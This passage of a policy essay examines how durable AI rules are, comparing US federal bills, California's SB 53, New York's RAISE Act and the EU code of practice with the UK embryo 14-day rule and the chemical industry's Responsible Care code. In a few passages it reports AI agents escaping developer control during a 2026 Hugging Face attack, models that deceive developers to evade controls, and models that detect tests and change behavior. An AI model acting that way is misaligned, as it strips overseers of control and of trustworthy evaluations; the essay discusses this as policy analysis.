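Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025) nine days before the Senate voted on the moratorium. In his signing message, which accompanies the Act's text, he wrote that if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules, he would have state agencies do whatever was necessary to protect federal funding. Texas could then have kept all the bans in law while officials stopped applying them.

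### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed one binding rule on AI-made content under the new administration. The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

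The criminal part applied at once. Platforms had a year to set up a system for removing an image within 48 hours of a valid request. When people began using Grok to undress strangers in photos around New Year 2026, prosecutors could already charge users who published nude fakes, but X did not yet have to meet the 48-hour deadline.

The Act restricts what people publish and what platforms leave online, but it does not stop a company from building and selling a nudifier. A separate bill, which the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would let victims sue both those who knowingly produce such images and those who distribute them. In June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as having passed only the Senate.

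Free speech groups object that the Act encourages platforms to remove too much. Platforms risk a penalty for leaving an illegal image online but not for removing a legal one in good faith, and they have only 48 hours to check and act on a request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act against platforms. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and critics fear that the agency might target platforms he dislikes and spare his allies.

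Repealing the Act would take a new law, so it is much harder to undo than Biden's order. But it has only existed under the president who signed it, so it is untested under one who opposes it. It had near-unanimous support partly because few politicians want to defend fake nudes of teenagers and because it places little burden on AI developers.

### Bills in Congress at the end of 2026

Rules for the most advanced models have made less progress. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September. By early December there were three serious proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state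 laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves testing to independent organizations. Obernolte, who led the July version with her, has not formally signed on to the new bill, though she says they are still talking.

The MONITOR Act, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, also relies on independent testers, but it would set up a licensing system under which a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This would turn the White House's current practice into a statute that a later president could not cancel alone.

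The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the strictest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the draft could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

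The draft's one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, wants her state to remain free to set its own safeguards. Her Democratic co-sponsor, Sara Jacobs, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" and says Americans' safety should never depend on "a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

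Under the SAFE AI Act, however, their safety would depend a good deal on the Commerce Department. CAISI is part of the department, and the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, who could block a release, at any time. A president who disliked the law could appoint officials who set low standards and block nothing, without any vote in Congress. The liability rules would be harder to neutralize if they let injured people sue.

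The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, four months before the next presidential term. A new president could therefore take office before officials had brought their first case under the new requirements. The sponsors also have to start again in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, because unpassed bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress.

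## From voluntary pledges to laws that enforce companies' own safety rules

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden's White House remained in place after his successor revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, among them Nvidia and Adobe, joined that September, followed by Apple in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept them. Under newer laws in California and New York, a company still writes its own safety framework but must publish and follow it. The EU has a related system that leaves companies less freedom.

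### The 2023 commitments and how companies scored

The companies promised to have experts attack their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publicly report their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same subjects took effect.

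In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

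The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined less than six months before the cut-off date. Companies did best on labeling AI-made content, with an average of 92%, but firms that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. The worst area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The lack of evidence here matters because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its developer's filters.

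A company that scored zero may still have kept its promises. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to publicize it. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The scores also don't distinguish the effect of the promises from ordinary business. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which a company selling a model would do anyway.

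Wang and colleagues note that the commitments stayed in place when President Trump revoked Biden's order. The companies had made them, so a new president had nothing to repeal. But Biden's White House had promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", and the next administration had no obligation to do so. The scores stop three weeks before the change of president, so they provide no evidence on whether the companies' conduct got worse afterwards. The commitments' survival is a modest achievement, because companies could ignore them with so little consequence that none needed to withdraw them.

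### Who must comply with California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The leading developers had already adopted this practice voluntarily. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

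The Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Only large developers, those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million including affiliated companies, must have a framework. A start-up with revenue of $40 million that trains such a model must still publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. But the Act's fines apply only to large developers, so the start-up could not be fined under the Act for failing to do either.

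The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A company must describe how it tests for dangerous abilities, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures its weights and how it handles the dangers of using its models internally.

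The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects, so one company can promise an outside test of every model while another promises to consult outsiders when it thinks this useful. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own frameworks. The enacted law has no such requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

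With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. It must send summaries of the risks from internal use of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries under California's public records law.

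### Changes, penalties and whistleblowers

A company must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If the change is a "material modification", the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act does not define the term.

A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its framework. The same maximum applies to failing to file a required report or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue for these fines. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.01% of that revenue, so bad publicity may well deter it more.

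SB 53 also protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

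Late amendments narrowed the group of workers SB 53 protects (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). SB 53 does not protect an engineer who trains models but has no safety role for reporting a danger that doesn't violate any law. If the same engineer reports a legal violation, California's general whistleblower law applies. SB 53 made that older law more useful to AI workers because a large developer that ignores its own published framework now breaks the law.

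A developer and a federal agency can loosen all these duties by contract, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with an agreement between them. For example, if a developer's framework promises that staff will review certain risky requests, but a Pentagon contract forbids the company to see any requests, the company can follow the contract.

### New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice

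New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

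The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the bill with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They removed the ban on deploying dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that a revenue test now determines which developers count as large, which narrows the group. The law still requires those developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York went further than California in one respect, by giving its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. The department could use this power to make vague frameworks more specific, but a later governor's appointees could also use it to relax the requirements.

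The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as large-scale accidents or help with biological weapons. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have the same legal duty and must show in some other way that they meet it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

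Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises not to go ahead with a model that fails them. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework. If the Office considers the company's precautions inadequate, the AI Act lets the Commission demand better ones or restrict the model's sale.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
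|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
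| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The company | The company | The company at first, but the Commission can intervene |

All three systems share a weakness. Their thresholds are based on training, so they ignore the computing power a model uses when it works on a task, as *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out. In the paper's example, an ability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts at each problem. A developer could then fall below every threshold in the table. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

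### What happens when a company deletes a promise

Suppose a large developer's framework contains this sentence: "We will not release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards." The laboratory is booked until summer and a competitor is about to launch. On 1 March the company deletes the sentence, and on 20 March it releases the model untested. SB 53 requires the following:

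1. Until 1 March, the company must keep the promise. An untested release in February would have broken the law.
2. By 20 March, it must publish its report on the new model, including how far outsiders took part in assessing the risks. It cannot pretend that the laboratory tested anything.
3. By 31 March, it must publish the changed framework and a justification. Removing a condition for release is surely a material modification, even without a definition.

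SB 53 allows the deletion without any official's approval, and the company's stated reason can be weak as long as it is not false or misleading. The company could say "Our competitors do not wait for outside tests," but saying "Our research found that outside tests add nothing" would violate the Act if it had done no such research.

The public might learn of the change eleven days after the model was released. The Act leaves unclear whether a deleted promise still binds the company until the new version is published. The attorney general could argue that it does, since otherwise a company could change its framework in private on the morning of a release and explain the change a month later.

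The same deletion would be riskier in the EU. A company that has signed the code must send the AI Office the updated framework within five business days, with a record of what it changed and why. The code also generally expects outside evaluation of these models, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. A long waiting list at one laboratory would probably not qualify for that second exception. Even if the company left the code, it would have to show that it had mitigated the risk.

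Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It published the new policy with its reasons, which is all that SB 53 could have required. The Act may not have applied to the promise, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its scaling policy as voluntary. A company can therefore put modest promises in the document that California enforces and keep ambitious ones in a voluntary policy.

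### The first alleged breaches

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had classified the model as high risk, but the group said OpenAI did not appear to have added those safeguards.

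OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, it said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had included this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model. No fine or court ruling under SB 53 appears to have followed. The dispute shows how hard these laws are to enforce, because the company that wrote the rule can also explain what the rule means. A court would not have to accept that explanation, but vague wording makes a violation harder to prove.

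SB 53 mostly did not apply to a more serious incident, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents and lasted two and a half days. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the Act's definitions, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Financial damage counts only as part of a catastrophe, for which it must exceed $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

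California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. The heading of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. He seeks fines of only $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he sued, but he also wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take any profits from the alleged violations. By contrast, SB 53 provides only for fines against a developer that breaks its own framework.

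The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled. If the numbers are right, a subpoena and an investigation revealed more than 50 incidents that had stayed hidden under a transparency law.

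By then OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Legal force for a limit the company chooses

Supporters of the mixed form point out that AI is hard to regulate because it changes so fast. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that early rules may lock in bad policies, while late ones may leave society unprotected. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design the precautions, and it gives officials ways to check their claims. If a better test for dangerous abilities appears, a company can adopt it without waiting for legislators. Meanwhile, the company's current promises are legally binding, unlike the White House commitments.

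The law also makes it harder for a company to break its own safety rules unnoticed. Under a voluntary policy, a manager who is late with a test can skip it and hope nobody notices. Under SB 53, the manager risks a fine for the company and a report from a legally protected colleague. Many broken promises probably come from this kind of lapse rather than from a decision to abandon safety, so the law helps even if the fines are small.

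Critics can answer that the law requires companies to be honest about their limits but still lets them choose those limits. SB 53 makes it riskier to break a promise in secret but does very little to deter a company from dropping it openly. The law may even discourage good promises, because a company that commits to outside testing can be fined for missing a test, while a company that never made the commitment can't. Lawyers will therefore advise their clients to write "we may consider" instead of "we will". Frameworks must cover ten subjects, which limits how empty they can be, but a company can cover all ten in cautious language.

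Disclosure may also reveal less as models improve. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that transparency works well when a company is hiding information, but much less well when a model can detect a test and change its behavior. The company could then publish its results honestly and still mislead both itself and everyone else. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on one person's ratings of six systems of oversight. The objection applies more strongly to laws that depend on companies' own assessments than to laws that ban a practice outright.

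Singer and colleagues accept that more should follow SB 53, including stronger independent evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Legislators could also change when companies must disclose revisions to their safety frameworks, while still letting companies write them. If a developer had to announce a weaker framework 30 days before using it, instead of up to 30 days after adopting it, employees, customers and officials would have a month to object while the old one was still in force.

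## How statutes and voluntary codes have lasted in other fields

Most AI rules are only a few years old, so it is too early to tell how such limits hold up over decades. Other fields have longer records. Embryo researchers have worked under a limit that was both a statute and a professional guideline, and the American chemical industry has run a voluntary code since 1989. Political scientists have also measured how long American laws and programs survive.

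### The 14-day rule for human embryos

British law forbids researchers to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for longer than 14 days. They must stop sooner if the embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. The limit applies whatever the purpose of the work, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains.

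A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the 14-day limit on human embryo research in 1984, and Parliament enacted it in 1990. Warnock admitted that the exact number was somewhat arbitrary but wanted one that was easy to check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her reason: "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." Scientists had good reason to accept the limit because, as Veitch's *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* reported before the law passed, ministers were offering members of Parliament a choice between research under strict limits and what amounted to a complete ban.

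For about 25 years the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 to 13 days. Laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it rather than because of technical limits, according to a Nuffield Council on Bioethics briefing for a parliamentary debate in June 2026.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, had the same limit in its guidelines, which have no legal force but are followed by many universities, funders and journals. In 2021, five years after scientists had come within reach of the limit, the society took longer experiments off its list of prohibited research and left them to special review in countries where the law and public opinion allow them. The change made no difference in Britain, where the statute still applied, but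 mattered more in countries such as the United States, which has no federal law setting a time limit.

The British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has also recommended a longer legal limit. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* describes the plan the HFEA agreed in November 2024, under which researchers could apply case by case to grow embryos for up to 28 days. Parliament would have to amend the Act, including its reference to the primitive streak, which would otherwise still stop most experiments at about two weeks. Parliament had still not changed the law when the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, finished its own review on 8 December 2026 and recommended a limit of 30 days.

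### Strength or slowness

Supporters of a longer limit think the delay harms patients. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026) that scientists need to study the stages at which congenital conditions and miscarriages arise. An article in PoliticsHome complains more broadly that Parliament has updated the embryology act only once in 35 years and that the act could hinder innovation.

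Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, doubts the promised benefits of a longer limit. She recalls that scientists once predicted cures for all kinds of diseases from embryonic stem cells, and notes that the people making the new promises stand to gain most directly from a longer limit. She also questions whether the rule ever restrained anyone, since scientists began asking for an extension as soon as exceeding the limit seemed feasible.

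The statute has lasted 36 years, but according to Smajdor's history, only about the last ten tested it. It held during those ten years, against the wishes of many researchers and eventually of the regulator itself. The professional guideline did not hold, and the society that wrote it represents many of the scientists it restrained.

The slow procedure also forced supporters of change to persuade people outside their field. The Nuffield review included a public dialogue with 110 participants. The HFEA had to consider the views of people who oppose all embryo research and people who want more work on the first 14 days before any extension. The campaign group Right To Life UK still accuses the regulator of ignoring "overwhelming opposition" to looser safeguards. If the medical benefits are real, this caution is keeping them from patients, but the length of the delay doesn't show whether they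 are real.

Scientists can now build embryo-like structures from stem cells. Legislators did not foresee this when they passed the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and the Act's 14-day limit on embryo research does not clearly cover these structures. A ban that names one technology can therefore remain unchanged while researchers move to another.

One statute and one guideline are a small sample, but the guideline's history resembles that of Anthropic's promise to pause training. Both lasted while they were easy to follow, and their makers revised them when they began to restrict work that people wanted to do. An AI ban on something that no system can yet do will look durable for the same reason the 14-day rule did in 1995, when no one could grow a human embryo in the lab for that long.

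The 14-day embryo rule's best feature is its simple number, which is harder to copy in AI because the technology changes so quickly. An embryo at day 14 has reached the same stage today as in 1990, but a model trained with 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's law, becomes more capable as training methods improve. The threshold stays easy to check, but a ten-year debate about moving it would outlast many generations of models. Bans on conduct, such as scraping images of faces, should stay useful longer because they don't depend on how capable a system is.

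### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who compared trade associations' environmental codes, found that associations adopt them in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. The American chemical industry's main association launched its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

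The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. A company could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by redesigning its factories or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but in the first decade never expelled one for breaking the code.

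*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program reduced pollution, using reports that federal law requires from factories handling large amounts of toxic chemicals. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including the years before the program began. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, but these were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

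The researchers gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of industry. Its score was the difference:

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.

Suppose dye factories with 200 workers typically emit 100 units. One that emits 130 counts as dirty, even if a much larger plant emits 500. If it emits 110 the next year and the typical level for such factories is still 100, it has improved by 20. King and Lenox averaged these scores for each firm and compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members, allowing for differences in starting emissions, size, public visibility and product mix.

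Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a tenth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm with itself before and after joining or leaving, although few firms did either. The researchers are therefore more confident that the program did not speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down.

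The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully point to progress. But after 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than two among members, a difference that would not have been visible in a company's own figures.

Dirtier firms were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suspect that some used membership as a kind of insurance, since a company could point to the code after an accident or in a lawsuit without having changed much. But members may simply have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study also did not measure worker safety or accidents, where the code may have done more good.

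### Outside checks and the threat of regulation

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Joseph Rees had judged highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute covered fewer companies than Responsible Care, and they competed less because the government regulated them. The institute could also turn to a regulator. It twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

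The chemical association later strengthened its program. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He concludes that successful programs rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often on outside auditors. His conclusion supports audits in general, but it does not show whether the chemical companies' emissions fell faster after outside audits began.

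Safety frameworks under California's SB 53 resemble the original chemical code because companies choose their own targets, but the state can fine large developers that violate their frameworks. The EU's code of practice is closer to the nuclear case because a regulator can intervene.

Cheating should be easier to notice among the few leading AI developers than among 160 chemical firms. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry is often harmed when firms fail to regulate themselves, which gives careful companies a reason to watch careless ones. But AI companies compete much more fiercely than nuclear utilities do, and Anthropic gave its rivals' behavior as its main reason for dropping the promise to pause.

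AI also has no equivalent of the public record of emissions. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because both had to report the same chemicals to the government. Researchers who scored companies on the White House commitments had to rely on what each company chose to publish about itself. Nobody can run a similar test of whether safety frameworks reduce harm until developers have to report incidents in a uniform way.

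### How long American laws and programs last

Statutes change more often than people assume. A 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every federal program founded over three decades (UChicago News, *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*). Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) studied full repeals of major laws, and *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) studied amendments.

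| Study | Data | Event studied | Influence of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry, Burden and Howell | 2,059 federal programs founded from 1971 to 2003 | Cuts, alterations and terminations | More frequent when control of Congress changes party |
| Ragusa and Birkhead | 89 major repeals from 1877 to 2012 | Repeal | More likely once voters remove the coalition that passed the law |
| Maltzman and Shipan | Significant laws passed by Congress | Amendment, whether it strengthens or weakens the law | More likely if a diverse coalition passed the law; later politics and court rulings also matter |

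In LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, Ragusa and Birkhead explain that they borrow their method, survival analysis, from medicine. Doctors use it to estimate how long patients live with an illness and how treatments affect this. Ragusa and Birkhead use it to estimate how long a law will last before Congress repeals it, and which political conditions shorten or lengthen that time.

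A change of majority is one of the biggest threats to a statute. Repeals spike when a united party takes control of Congress after a long time in the minority, as Republicans did in 1994. Program terminations also rose in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Repeals are less likely when the House and Senate are far apart politically, which fits veto player theory.

Young programs are the most vulnerable. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik says a program has a 4% to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between 34% and 40% of programs would change substantially or end within a decade. Almost every AI law is less than ten years old.

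Maltzman and Shipan find that a strong, unified coalition can better protect its policy from later changes, which is more surprising because people often expect a broad compromise to last. They add in a project report that Congress amends laws sooner when they were passed under divided government. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 while President Trump remains in office, so any federal AI law passed in the following two years would be passed under divided government.

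According to the project description, a law's expected durability matters even before anyone changes it, because a company that expects legislators to repeal or revise a duty has less reason to spend money complying with it. A firm that thinks the EU may postpone its high-risk duties again could therefore rationally put off preparing, then cite its own unreadiness as a reason for delay.

These findings apply only partly to AI. Most of the American laws have nothing to do with technology, and an amendment can strengthen a law, as the EU's new bans on intimate images did. There is also less evidence on Europe. *EU law revisions and legislative drift* (Borghetto and Mäder, 2014) noted that researchers had largely ignored what happens to EU laws after enactment.

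A change in the governing coalition also explains some AI cases poorly, though it fits the revocation of Biden's executive order. Democrats governed Colorado both when the state passed its AI Act and when it replaced the act. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when it proposed the EU's AI Act and when it proposed to simplify it. In both places, compliance costs seem to have changed legislators' minds before the laws' main duties took effect.

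Counting repeals can also make laws look more durable than they are, because a law can lose major provisions without being repealed. Members of Congress voted more than fifty times between 2013 and 2016 to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, as Ragusa and Birkhead note in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*. The law survived, but Scheffler (2024) shows that Congress or the courts have since repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect. One was a tax on expensive employer health plans, due to start in 2018, which Congress postponed twice and repealed in 2019.

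Postponed rules are easy to remove because nobody has yet benefited from them and few companies have paid to comply. Colorado removed its original AI Act after postponing it once, and the EU's high-risk duties face the same risk until they begin in December 2027.

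## Does binding law move capture from companies to legislatures?

Colorado and the EU both postponed duties that companies had complained about, and Colorado then dropped most of them. People who think that law merely moves lobbying from company boards to parliaments can cite both cases. Economists and political scientists have argued about similar claims in other industries for half a century, and some have worked out how to tell capture from ordinary politics.

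### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. Governments have the power to coerce, which even the largest company lacks, and Stigler expected any industry with enough political influence to try to use that power. It might ask for subsidies, fixed prices, measures against competing products or limits on new rivals.

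Subsidies draw new firms into an industry to share the money, which makes them less attractive to the firms already there. American oil refiners got limits on imports instead. By Stigler's figures, these limits cost the public $5 billion a year, although the industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash.

Rules can also hold back a competitor. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Wear on the roads can hardly explain the difference. Stigler compared truck weight limits across the states and found them looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where trucks threatened railroads less because the railroads mostly carried goods over long distances. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so the public's interest in its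 roads seems to have mattered too.

In a later essay on Stigler's article, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. An anniversary article in ProMarket praises his work but calls his most famous claim, that as a rule industries acquire regulation, an overstatement.

Capture can take two nearly opposite forms. Companies may weaken a rule, for example by winning a delay or an exemption. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call this "corrosive" capture. Companies may also welcome a strict rule because it shuts out rivals. A company that sells hiring software gains from a weak duty to test for bias, but once it has paid for the tests, it may gain even more from a strict duty that a start-up cannot afford to meet.

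AI regulation seems vulnerable to capture. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes fast, where companies know far more than officials, and where a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who recognize that they don't understand AI ask experts for advice, and many of those experts work for the companies the lawmakers want to regulate.

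In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing what officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. The experts mainly feared weak rules, no rules or rules that overemphasize some goals. The study identifies ways companies may influence policy, but interviews cannot measure how much that influence changed any law.

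Groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that pressure is also likely from universities, health care, lawyers and media companies, since AI threatens their incomes. For example, a hospital association could press for a ban on AI diagnosis to protect patients, its members' fees or both.

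### What would count as proof

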